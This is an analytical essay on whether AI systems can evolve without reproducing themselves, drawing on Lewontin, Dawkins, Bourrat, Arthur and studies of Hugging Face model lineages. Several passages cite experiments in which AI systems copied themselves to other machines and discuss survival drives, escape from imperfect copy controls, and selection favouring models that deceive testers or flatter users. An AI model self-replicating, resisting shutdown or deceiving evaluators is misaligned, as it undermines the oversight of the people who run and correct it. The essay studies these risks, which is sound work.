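# Does AI Evolution Require Self-Reproduction with Heritable Error?

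## The argument that AI cannot evolve unless it reproduces

Through natural selection, traits that help organisms survive and breed become common over generations. It produced eyes and wings, and also habits that people fear in one another, such as putting one's own survival first and fighting over food, mates and rank. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces the question of whether the same process could act on machines to the English novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world.

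A common reassurance starts from the observation that AI systems do not breed. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution by selection requires self-reproduction with heritable error.
2. AI systems do not reproduce in this way unless someone makes them do so.
3. Law and engineering can keep it so.
4. Without such evolution, AI systems will not acquire selfish or survival-seeking traits.

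Therefore, restricting self-copying removes this route to catastrophe.

Several of these terms need defining before anyone can judge the argument. Selection is a process in which some variants last longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits. Reproduction is the making of a new entity that resembles the one it came from, no matter who makes it. Self-reproduction is reproduction in which the entity copies itself, without a human deciding on the copying or performing it. A heritable error is an unplanned change that occurs during copying and that later copies inherit.

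The reasoning behind premise 1 is that a useful trait disappears with its owner if nothing reproduces, and no new types appear if everything reproduces perfectly. Most computer viruses copy themselves perfectly, and Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they spread at different rates but have no source of mutations. Boudry and Friederich write that evolution by natural selection needs copying that is highly accurate but not perfect.

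Premises 1 to 3 imply only that AI systems will not evolve. The argument needs premise 4 to conclude that they are safe, since a system that never evolved might acquire a drive to survive in some other way. Premise 1 also has to be true in its strong form, because if selection can work on things that somebody else copies, a ban on self-copying does not stop selection.

### Who has held which part

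None of the writers usually associated with this argument states all four premises, and some make claims that are hard to reconcile with the rest of it.

*Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (Pagel, 2015) is an evolutionary biologist's answer to a question that the website Edge put to scientists and writers about machines that think. Pagel argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. Humans have aspirations, in his view, because they are replicating organisms that came through cut-throat competition, which is roughly premise 4. But he says that machines might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or gasoline to survive and could alter their own behaviour. He does not mention reproduction in this exception. Machines that merely outlasted one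 another, adjusting as they went, would apparently be enough, which counts against premise 1. He adds that people would have to set such a process in motion, a remark close to premise 2, and he recommends watching for it closely but does not propose restricting copying.

Raza (2015), answering the same question in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to the full argument. He held that only a fully Darwinian process could give a creature goals of its own. An AI would need a long evolution involving "reproduction with variability and natural selection", which he wrote it will not get because nobody is talking about artificial life. He concluded that designers will give it whatever values they choose. This covers premises 1, 2 and 4, though Raza writes "variability" where the argument above has "error", a looser word that also covers deliberate changes. Raza says nothing about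 law. He also assumes that evolution is slow, since he limits his claim to what people could achieve on "a less-than-geological timescale". Boudry and Friederich, setting out the opposing case, point out that digital copying could be orders of magnitude faster than even viral reproduction. If that is right, the slowness of biological evolution offers little protection once the other conditions are met.

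The best-known statement of premise 4 is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They argued against the film plot in which a clever enough computer fights to stay switched on. Intelligence, they said, does not produce a drive to dominate, just as horns do not. It is a means of achieving goals, and in animals natural selection supplied those goals. AI systems, they wrote, "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so these systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

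Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. The comparison shows that intelligence can occur without dominance. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because elephants and orangutans both evolved and differ in their way of life. The essay discusses where AI systems came from, but not self-copying, copying errors or rules against either. It therefore supports premise 4 for systems with the history that AI had in 2019 and leaves open what would follow if that history changed.

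The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins ties the danger to copying more directly than any of the others. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he calls anything capable of self-replication a potential existential threat and says that intelligence on its own is not one (quoted in Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*). In an interview the same year, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, he said that computers do not evolve because they do not replicate, and that "you don't get evolution unless you're self replicating". When Fridman objected that companies would find self-reproducing products tempting, Hawkins replied that society has to regulate many things that make money and do harm. He advised engineers, "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system".

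This gives premise 1 without the part about error, premise 2, something like premise 3, and the conclusion. Hawkins also believes a version of premise 4, but for a different reason. His confidence that intelligent machines will not form their own goals comes from understanding the mechanism he wants to build, a modelling system that he compares to a map, which has no goals. This reasoning does not necessarily apply to systems whose makers did not design their inner workings piece by piece.

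Hawkins defines self-replication as copying that involves nothing except the thing that replicates. He doubts that anyone will achieve this with machines for a century, since a factory that builds factories would have to find its own raw materials and energy. That is reasonable for hardware, but the factory example does not apply to the virtual world, which he mentions only in passing. A program can copy itself without gathering raw materials, as long as it has a computer that somebody else has already built.

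*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defends premise 4 but drops most of the others. It argues that organisms have values because they must constantly rebuild and feed themselves or die, and that natural selection turned this need into an inner drive. A language model (an AI system that produces text) has no such need. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power. Yet Heylighen accepts that AI systems undergo selection. He says users and markets keep the useful ones, which favours systems that please people, even to the point of flattery. His reassurance therefore depends on what the selection rewards. Whether the systems copy themselves matters only insofar as self-copying would take the choice away from users.

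### Lewontin's three conditions

Premise 1 is a claim about evolutionary theory, and the usual place to check it is a list that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew up. In condensed form, the conditions that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, took from Darwin are:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
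- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While these hold, Lewontin wrote, a population will undergo evolutionary change.

His own example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes, the other divides every 30, and they start in equal numbers. A strain that doubles every T minutes grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t minutes, so the ratio of fast to slow cells is 2^(t/20 − t/30), or 2^(t/60), which doubles every hour. After ten hours there are 1,024 fast cells for every slow one, and the fast strain makes up 99.9 percent of the population. The strains vary, the difference affects how many descendants each leaves, and daughter cells divide at the same rate as their mother cell. The cells never run short of food, and neither strain affects the other.

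No cell has to mutate, either. Both strains were in the broth at the start, and selection changed their proportions. Errors would matter later, because once the fast strain has taken over, selection has little to act on until a new type appears. The phrase "with heritable error" is sensible to that extent. A population needs new differences if selection is to be cumulative, meaning that each gain persists and later gains build on it, as they must to produce anything as complicated as an eye. Lewontin's list doesn't specify where these differences come from, so copying mistakes are one possible source, but the list doesn't require changes to be accidental.

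The list does not mention self-copying either. Lewontin pointed out that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance: a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. He did require some kind of reproduction. He wrote that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and that if none of the first complex molecules on the young Earth served as a template for its own production, there could be no heredity and so no natural selection among them. His account therefore supports the part of premise 1 that requires reproduction, but not the words "self" and "error".

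Lewontin restated the conditions in 1978. His earlier version required offspring to inherit fitness, while the later one requires them to inherit their parents' traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Neither version specifies who does the copying or whether the copier makes mistakes.

The stricter wording more plausibly comes from Richard Dawkins, the biologist who introduced the word "replicator" in the 1970s as a generalisation of the gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that natural selection requires replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction. Good replicators last a long time and make many accurate copies. But Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include a page in a photocopier, so even his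 definition does not strictly require a replicator to copy itself.

### What copying an AI system involves

An organism passes on its genes and builds a new body in one connected process. With an AI system, people can copy several different things, and which of the argument's premises are true depends on what they copy.

A model's weights are a file of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights and have it predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct words a little more likely. Later stages of training use other signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate the model's answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Fine-tuning is further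 training that starts from finished weights, for example to teach a general model to write legal letters. It produces a new file that differs slightly from the old one. In evolutionary terms, the new file looks like a descendant with a modification, except that somebody chose to make the change.

The weights file is large but otherwise ordinary, and anyone with access can copy it exactly. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, so strangers copy it all the time. This copying is reproduction in the broad sense, but it is not self-reproduction.

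To use a model, someone loads its weights onto processors and runs them, and each running copy is called an instance. A company can start thousands of instances from one file to meet demand and shut them down an hour later without changing the file. Instances usually retain nothing from their work. As Heylighen notes, the weights of today's language models are frozen after training, and at most a stored history of the conversation carries over from one exchange to the next, as part of the model's input. Later instances have no access to what an earlier one produced unless someone saves the text or trains on it.

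The last case is the AI agent, a model running in software that lets it take actions such as executing code or using accounts. An agent has written instructions and often a memory, made up of notes that it saves and rereads, all stored in small text files. Copying an agent can mean copying only those files and connecting them to the same model over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The files are also the easiest part to change, since the agent may rewrite them during ordinary work, and a copy will start from the rewritten version.

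"AI systems do not reproduce" could mean that a weights file never duplicates itself unaided, which is true of any file. It could also mean that no running agent can copy its own weights or notes onto another machine and start them there. This second claim depends on what AI systems can do, and it has become harder to defend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as a system copying itself, spreading across computing infrastructure and adapting to obstacles without human help, and reports that models can already do many of the component tasks.

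Critics dispute each premise. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and, more recently, Harris in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reject premise 1 by describing AI evolution that begins while humans still control the copying. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection under such control resembles the domestication of animals and need not favour selfishness. The experiments in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), in which AI systems copied themselves to another device, count against premise 2. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels dispute premise 3 in a study summarised by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour whatever escapes it. Others reject premise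 4 without appealing to evolution, arguing that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead", a line Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

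## Whether selection needs reproduction

Lewontin's conditions assume that entities leave offspring. Some philosophers and biologists think this is too narrow, because things that never reproduce can still differ in how long they last. Their view matters for AI because a model in training and an agent that rewrites its own notes both change without being copied.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "selection" for several processes. A sieve only removes the less durable members of a fixed set. Selection by persistence is any process that favours variants because they last longer, which includes sieves but also cases where new variants keep appearing. In cumulative selection, gains build on one another. Premise 1 has to be about cumulative selection if the argument is to reassure anyone, because neither of the other processes can plausibly produce complicated traits unless it is also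 cumulative.

### Survivors that leave no offspring

The standard example of a sieve is a beach. Granite is mostly feldspar and quartz, with some mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn into clay, while the quartz grains survive and wash down streams to the shore. The remaining grains are on average more and more resistant to weathering, though none of them reproduces. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2014) uses the example to argue against the usual definitions of natural selection, which exclude it.

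Bourrat also simulated this kind of process. The simplest version began with 5,000 entities, called survivors, each with a fixed, randomly chosen chance between 0 and 0.99 of lasting through each time step. After ten steps, about 410 should remain, and their average chance should have risen from 0.5 to about 0.9. About 18 should remain after 100 steps, and eventually none. Since each survivor's chance is fixed, the average rises only because the fragile ones disappear sooner.

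A company that released ten chatbots, never altered them and withdrew the least popular one each year would only be filtering them. The last chatbot might well be the most flattering of the ten, but it would be no more flattering than when it was released.

Bourrat concedes that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in a population that survives without reproducing, even if its members can mutate, unless the population is very lucky or enormous. An eye, for example, requires many useful changes in succession. With reproduction, the first change can spread to a million descendants, and the next can occur in any of them. Without it, the next change must occur in the same individual as the first, before that individual dies.

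### How reproduction could itself evolve

So far this favours premise 1. But Bourrat argues that selection can produce reproduction and heredity, and the later simulations add them piece by piece.

In one of Bourrat's simulations, only one individual, the founder, could produce others, and its offspring inherited nothing from it, not even the ability to reproduce. In the run that Bourrat reports, the founder died before step 300 and the whole population was gone by about step 700. In the next simulation, the founder could pass on the ability to reproduce to at most a fifth of its offspring. The population crashed for about 15 steps but was back at full size by about step 100. This limited heredity kept the population going but did not improve it. The most durable type levelled off at about 5 percent, because a durable parent's offspring were no more durable than any others. When Bourrat made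 offspring inherit their parent's durability, the most durable type took over.

The last two simulations let heredity vary. In the first, mutations were equally likely to raise or lower the share of offspring that could reproduce and the accuracy with which parents passed on that ability. The increases spread because their carriers left more descendants that could reproduce, and after about 104,000 steps more than 99.5 percent of the population could do so. Bourrat then let the inheritance of durability vary in the same way. Average survival rose only from 0.5 to 0.575 in the first 130,000 steps, then rose quickly to the maximum once heredity had become accurate.

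These results show that heredity does not have to be reliable at the start. They do not show that selection can create reproduction from nothing, because Bourrat put the first reproducing individual into the population by hand. The last simulation is also good evidence that heredity matters a lot, since selection achieved very little in the first 130,000 steps, when there was almost no heredity. But the models undermine the idea that a population is harmless as long as its members copy themselves badly, because selection can improve the copying.

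### Groves, spreadsheets and borrowed microbes

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard went further than Bourrat and argued that evolutionary success consists in lasting, and that reproduction is only one way to last. His main example, quoted at length in Papale's *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (2021), is the quaking aspen. Aspens can grow from seed, but they also send up new trunks from their roots, so what looks like a forest may be one organism. Some groves have spread this way for thousands of years, crowding out other species. Bouchard counts these groves as an evolutionary success because they persist and grow, even without leaving separate offspring.

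Papale sympathises with Bouchard's aim but rejects the example of the grove. Trunks produce other trunks, the trunks differ, and some spots on the hillside suit them better than others. The grove therefore evolves as a population of reproducing trunks. Papale adds that persistence alone lets Bouchard explain changes in how common existing traits are, but not where new traits come from.

Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014) distinguishes two things that reproduction does. It makes new members, so that the population does not dwindle, and it provides inheritance, which makes the new members resemble the ones that did well. Charbonneau argues that selection needs the effects of both on the population as a whole, but does not need individual parents to produce them. The population's make-up has to reflect past selection, an effect Charbonneau calls memory, but something other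 than parenthood could produce that effect.

In Charbonneau's thought experiment, as both critics and supporters retell it, a researcher synthesises bacteria that cannot divide, adds a poison, and records in a spreadsheet how many of each type survive. The researcher then synthesises a new batch in the surviving proportions, poisons it, and repeats the process. The most resistant type comes to dominate even though no bacterium is the parent of any other.

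Papale built on this to rewrite Lewontin's conditions without mentioning parents. In its minimal form, selection needs memory, which Papale defines as a correlation between successive states of the population, and variation that affects fitness. This form explains changes in proportions. The full or "paradigmatic" form, the one that can produce adaptations, also needs regeneration, which is the population's ability to maintain its numbers by any process that makes new members.

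Papale's real-life candidate is the holobiont, an animal or plant together with all the microbes that live in it. In a mathematical model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden and colleagues, holobionts with more helpful microbes multiply faster, but their young pick up microbes at random from a common pool. Many earlier holobionts contribute to each new one, so no particular one is its parent. Helpful microbes still become more common over time.

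Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply that none of these cases works. They define lineage-forming reproduction as reproduction in which a new individual has identifiable parents. They accept that things without parents, such as quartz grains, can undergo weak selection, but claim that parents are necessary for the kind of selection that builds complex adaptations, at least in biology.

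Zhang and Li accept that holobionts can regenerate without parents, but deny that selection acts on such a holobiont as a whole. A lethal mutation in the host kills it, while most of its microbes can survive in the environment or move into other hosts. The partners' fates are therefore too loosely linked for the whole to build up complex adaptations. Zhang and Li also object that no batch of the synthetic bacteria descends from the one before, and that the researcher does everything. They compare the population to a swimmer whom nobody would call good, because somebody else controls every movement from under the water.

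They conclude that accounts like Charbonneau's and Papale's are too liberal, because these accounts count the synthetic bacteria as a full case of evolution. They also find the accounts too strict. Suppose half of a population is black and half is white, and each black individual has three black offspring while each white individual has one white offspring. The next generation is 75 percent black, which is an ordinary case of selection. But the two generations differ considerably in composition, so on Papale's definition the population has a poor memory.

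It seems Papale could answer the objection that the account is too strict by saying that memory exists when the new proportions depend on the old ones and on how selection changed them, which here predicts 75 percent. The objection that the account is too liberal is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on why one is asking. A biologist wants to know whether the bacteria themselves have the capacity to evolve, while someone worried about AI wants to know what traits will come out of the laboratory. If the scores in a company's spreadsheet kept leading it to select models that deceived their testers, the later models would be deceptive whether or not the models themselves had the capacity to evolve.

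Much AI development would count as evolution even by Zhang and Li's standard. They accept that domestic pigeons evolve under selective breeding, because each pigeon hatches from an egg that an earlier pigeon laid. A model that a company fine-tunes from an older one has a parent in much the same sense. A model that the company trains from scratch, using records of what worked before, is closer to the synthetic bacteria. Zhang and Li also leave open whether cultural evolution requires parents, and AI systems are arguably a case of cultural evolution, since people make and imitate them.

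### A lock that nobody copies

All of these cases involve populations, but the central example in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) does not. It is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z. The combination is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a phrase that Dawkins took from *Hamlet* to make a similar point about evolution.

Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase comes up at once would take, on average, 26^23 tries, or about 3.5 × 10^32. That is about 10^25 years, around a quadrillion times the age of the universe. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes, even in the slower case where the letters must come right one at a time from left to right.

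For a phrase of L letters and an alphabet of b letters, let μ be the chance that a wrong wheel changes on a given try, and let p = μ/b be the chance that it changes to the right letter. In Dawkins's case every wrong wheel spins each time, so μ is 1 and p is 1/26. The expected waiting times are:

| Search | Expected number of tries | The 23-letter lock at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| Random: all letters must be right at once | b^L | about 10^25 years |
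| Ordered: letters stay, but must come in sequence | L/p − (L − 1) | about 10 minutes |
| Unordered: letters stay and may come in any order | about (ln L + γ)/p, where γ ≈ 0.577 | about a minute and a half |

In the ordered case, each letter takes 1/p tries on average, so L letters take L/p, minus a small correction because one try sometimes gets two or more letters right. In the unordered case, if d letters are still missing, the chance that one of them comes right on the next try is roughly dp, so the average wait is about 1/(dp). Adding up these waits from the first letter to the last gives (1/p)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L), and the sum in brackets is close to ln L + γ. The average number of tries therefore grows exponentially with the length of the phrase in the random search, in proportion to the length in the ordered search, and only with its logarithm in the unordered search.

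Real evolution should lie somewhere between the two cumulative cases. Arthur illustrates this with word puzzles. If any string of letters is allowed, HEAD can become TAIL in four steps, taken in any order. If every intermediate has to be a proper word, the route is more restricted and takes five steps: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Organisms face a similar restriction, since every ancestor has to be able to live, but they usually have more than one route.

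No lock in this model makes another lock. In the philosopher Karen Neander's version, which uses a lottery ticket, it makes no difference whether the player copies the correct numbers onto a new ticket or erases the wrong ones and tries again on the old one. Running many locks at once cannot replace keeping gains. A billion people spinning a billion locks at random would still need about 10^16 years to find the phrase.

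From this Arthur draws three conditions for cumulative selection in any system:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. How long the present state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

Arthur calls the third condition memory, which refers to the history of one system, whereas Charbonneau's term refers to the make-up of a population. Together the conditions produce a loop. A change that makes the system less stable soon gives way to another, while one that makes it more stable lasts longer. The system comes to spend most of its time in durable states, and it can reach new ones from there without starting again. Progress slows over time. With all 23 letters missing, the next spin of the lock has a 59 percent chance of fixing at least one, but with one letter missing the chance is under 4 percent.

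A single fruit fly fails the first condition because its genes stay the same throughout its life, and a language model whose weights nobody changes after release would fail it too. A population that drifts between eye colours that don't affect survival fails the second, and random guessing fails the third. But if an agent keeps notes, revises the ones that lead to failed tasks and leaves the others alone, its habits could meet all three conditions without anyone copying the agent. This is close to Pagel's exception for machines that can alter their own behaviour.

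Arthur derives Lewontin's conditions as a special case by treating a whole population as one system. If p now stands for the share of finches with long beaks and s for the advantage that long beaks give, the share changes at the rate sp(1 − p). Change is equally slow when nearly every finch has a long beak and when hardly any does, so both states are persistent. Persistence alone therefore does not explain why the population moves from few long beaks to many. It does so because long-beaked finches leave more offspring, which is the kind of detail that Zhang and Li want to keep in the definition.

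There are two other weak points. In the lock model, Arthur stipulates that the right letters stay. Arthur uses the model to estimate how long it would take to reach something improbable, such as an eye, and does not suggest that evolution knows its target. The model shows that keeping gains is sufficient if something keeps them, but not how often that happens without reproduction. The conditions also assume that the system survives its own changes. A single system might not survive its first bad change, whereas a population can lose a million members to bad mutations and carry on.

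### Gaia and neural networks

Gaia is the hypothesis that life and its surroundings on Earth form a single system that keeps itself habitable. Dawkins and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that such a system could not have evolved, because there is only one Earth and it does not reproduce. Arthur answers with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where white daisies cool their surroundings by reflecting sunlight and black daisies warm theirs by absorbing it. If the planet is already too hot, a state with many black daisies heats it further and soon collapses, while a state with many white ones lasts. The planet's reflectiveness therefore meets the three conditions, even though there is only one planet.

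Arthur treats Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares in Utah, the same way. A new trunk comes up at most 30 or 40 metres from an old one, so the grove thickens over the generations where the soil is good. If new trunks could come up anywhere, each would land on good soil only by chance, and the gain would be lost.

But daisies and aspen trunks both reproduce. Arthur sees no conflict, because the same events can be described either as competition among daisies or as selection on the planet. That seems right, but it means neither example shows complex adaptation arising without reproduction at any level. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the planetary description. It argues that selection by persistence compares configurations that exist side by side, so it is unsuitable for one-off entities such as the biosphere,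 although a table in the same paper lists Gaia among the things this kind of selection covers.

Neural networks are a better test, because their parts do not reproduce. A network has a state s, consisting of its weights, and a loss L, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual training method repeats the step s → s − η∇L. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it, scaled by a small learning rate η, lowers the loss.

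Arthur matches this to the three conditions as follows. The weights vary partly at random, because each step uses a random sample of the training data. Weights that give bad predictions produce large gradients and soon change, while good ones produce small gradients and change little. Each state resembles the last because the steps are small. Companies usually spread training over many processors that hold copies of the weights, but the copies receive the same adjustments, so no variants compete and training improves a single entity that keeps its gains.

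The obvious objection to counting gradient descent as selection is that its variation is biased. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas the gradient points towards improvement. Arthur excludes ordinary learning from cumulative selection for much the same reason, remarking that nobody learns French by talking random gibberish until French people reply. If learning French does not count, it is hard to see why gradient descent should, so training is at best a borderline case of selection. But present-day models are proof that accumulated directed change can build complicated abilities at least as well as accumulated random change, so this hardly matters for premise 1.

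Training keeps a weight's value if that value helps to predict the next word or please a rater. It does not select for how long the finished system will stay in use, unless the training tasks happen to reward that. Training therefore shows that complex traits can arise without reproduction, but not that a drive to survive is one of them.

### What reproduction adds

Thomas and colleagues make a more modest claim than Arthur. They build on a 2023 proposal by the scientist Michael Wong and others that minerals, stars and living things all undergo "selection for function", in which arrangements that work well enough to last become more common. They find this idea useful for describing systems whose lines of descent are missing or blurred, such as tumours, microbial films or the chemistry that preceded life, but they do not consider it a new process or a replacement for Darwinian explanations.

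Differences in persistence cannot produce cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variants. Without copying, the supply may come from systems that break up and regroup, or from parts that keep assembling at random. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) simulates the second case. Patterns form by chance from a replenished stock of elements and vanish at the end of their lifespans. When every pattern has the same lifespan, the population stays diverse. When lifespans differ, a few long-lived patterns come to dominate, without any copying from a template or any rule that scores the patterns. The paper presents this as selection pressure but does not claim that it amounts to open-ended evolution.

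The lock example helps explain why random assembly is limited. If each new arrangement starts from scratch, finding a better one means guessing the whole combination again, however long the good ones last. Improvements can accumulate when each attempt starts from the last success. Reproduction ensures this because offspring begin with what their parents had, but changing a single thing a little at a time ensures it too.

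Reproduction also replaces losses and allows many attempts at once. Suppose a hundred people spin locks side by side and, after each spin, all reset their locks to match the best one. At least one of them will find the next letter about 98 percent of the time, so the group finishes the ordered search in less than half a minute. One person working alone also finishes, but takes ten minutes. This speedup fits the view of Thomas and colleagues that Darwinian selection quickly overtakes mere persistence once reliable copying exists.

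Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Cumulative selection needs new variation, differences in how long variants last or how many copies they leave, and some way of keeping gains. In the living world, gains are nearly always kept through reproduction, and Zhang and Li may be right that biologists have found no clear exception. Sorting is also common without reproduction, but it produces little.

Some of the dispute is only about terminology. Arthur says that Pando and Gaia do not evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's sense, and uses a different name for what they do. Zhang and Li could agree with that without changing their position. For AI, the only question that matters is what a process without reproduction can build, because a dangerous trait is just as dangerous if biologists don't call the process that produced it evolution. Restricting copying would slow such a process and remove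 the spare copies that protect a population from harmful mutations, but it would not stop a single system from continuing to change and keeping the changes that work.

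## Reproducing oneself and being copied by others

Even where selection works through reproduction, premise 1 also requires that the entity reproduce itself. Samuel Butler rejected this requirement in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, the novel treats machines as reproducing collectively, since other machines make nearly all of them, and compares this with flowers that rely on bees for pollination. Butler wrote that people also take part, spending "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on breeding machines because they profit from better ones.

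The comparison with bees is imperfect. A bee carries the pollen, but the flower makes the pollen and grows the seed, whereas a steam engine contributes little to the next one except an example to imitate. Biologists and philosophers have several terms for distinguishing such cases.

### Replicators, interactors and reproducers

Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator covers anything that exists in copies, whoever makes them. He narrowed it with two labels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An active replicator affects its own chances of being copied. A germ-line replicator could have descendants indefinitely, like the genes in an egg cell and unlike those in a liver cell, which die with the body. The weights file of a popular open-weight model is both active and germ-line, because people copy it for what it can do and can keep copying it indefinitely. A single running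 instance is normally not germ-line.

Some of Dawkins's critics took "self-replicating" to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start copying itself. No biologist believes that, because genes depend on elaborate machinery in the cell to copy them. If "self" meant "without help", even genes would not be self-replicating, so any usable version of premise 1 has to allow some help.

The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators from interactors. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact. An interactor deals with its surroundings as a unit, and how well it does so affects which replicators become more common. In a rabbit population, the genes are replicators and each rabbit is an interactor. With AI, the weights file is the replicator and the running model is the interactor. Users never see the weights, but if they dislike the model's answers, the developer may stop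 copying the file.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, starts from reproduction and distinguishes three kinds of reproducer:

- **Simple reproducers** use their own machinery and take only energy and raw materials from outside. A bacterium is an example.
- **Collective reproducers** consist of parts that can themselves reproduce, largely with their own resources. An animal made of dividing cells is one.
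- **Scaffolded reproducers** reproduce only as part of something larger, or because some other entity reproduces them. His examples include chromosomes and viruses.

An AI model that people copy is a scaffolded reproducer, and so is Butler's steam engine. The strong form of premise 1 is therefore true only if scaffolded reproducers cannot evolve, but many do.

### Viruses, oranges and songs

A virus particle does almost nothing outside a cell. Once its genes enter a cell, the cell's machinery reads them, makes the virus's proteins and assembles new particles. Influenza depends on cells in this way, yet it evolves so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine.

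Navel oranges have no seeds, so the trees cannot multiply by themselves. A grower cuts a bud from one tree and grafts it onto the roots of another, and the bud grows into a new crown with the same genes as the tree it came from. Now and then a bud mutates, and the branch that grows from it bears fruit that ripens earlier or has a different colour. If growers like the fruit, they take buds from that branch, and the mutation spreads from orchard to orchard.

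In many bird species, the young learn their songs by listening to adults. A young bird sometimes gets a phrase wrong, and later birds may learn the altered version. The listening bird does the copying, so neither the song nor any gene for it has to contain the means of copying the phrase.

| | What carries the inherited traits | What makes the copies | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Its genes | The infected cell | Infecting cells and escaping the immune system |
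| Navel orange | Genes in the grafted bud | A grower | What growers and their customers like |
| Birdsong | A pattern of sound | A young bird | Which songs young birds hear and imitate |
| AI model | Its weights | People and their computers | What developers and users choose, and why |

All of these meet Lewontin's conditions. They are also ordinary cases of descent, since each new virus, tree or song comes from one or a few particular earlier ones. One can accept them without taking a side on the parentless populations that Charbonneau and Papale defend.

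### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to reproduce itself. His design has four parts. A constructor builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three.

When the machine reproduces, its controller first has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description without interpreting it, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description therefore serves first as instructions and then as text to copy. If the machine skipped the second step, its offspring would work but could not reproduce.

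The description can also include an extra device that has nothing to do with reproduction. A change to the device's description produces a different machine that can still reproduce and pass on the change, which is how self-reproducing machines could evolve. A change to the copier's description will usually produce a machine that can't reproduce.

A virus or a weights file has the description needed for reproduction but not the machinery. A language model's weights contain no copier, but any computer that runs the model already has a command for copying files. If an agent can use that command and has access to its own weights and another suitable computer, it has the machinery that the weights lack. It would still depend on people for chips and electricity, but bacteria depend on their surroundings too. The "self" in self-reproduction is thus a matter of degree, and an AI system could move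 closer to self-reproduction without any change in its weights if somebody gave it wider permissions.

### Two million models and their parents

The largest record of people copying and modifying AI models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there. They reconstructed the models' family trees from tags that developers use to record which model they started from.

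One family began with a language model from IBM and grew to 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantizations, which are copies that store each weight less precisely to save space. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one had many more than the other. Some other lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

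To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated the short text record attached to each model as its DNA. The record lists such things as the model's licence, languages and task. They then compared records by the terms they contained, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, but children often differed from their parents:

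- **Licence.** About 15 percent of the 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licences. The changes mostly ran from restrictive or commercial licences to looser ones, in some cases apparently against the terms of the original.
- **Task.** About 23 percent of children had a different task from their parent, for example classifying text where the parent generated it.
- **Language.** Children supported fewer languages than their parents, and the trend was strongly towards English alone.
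- **Documentation.** The parent's description page was on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30 percent of derived models had pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

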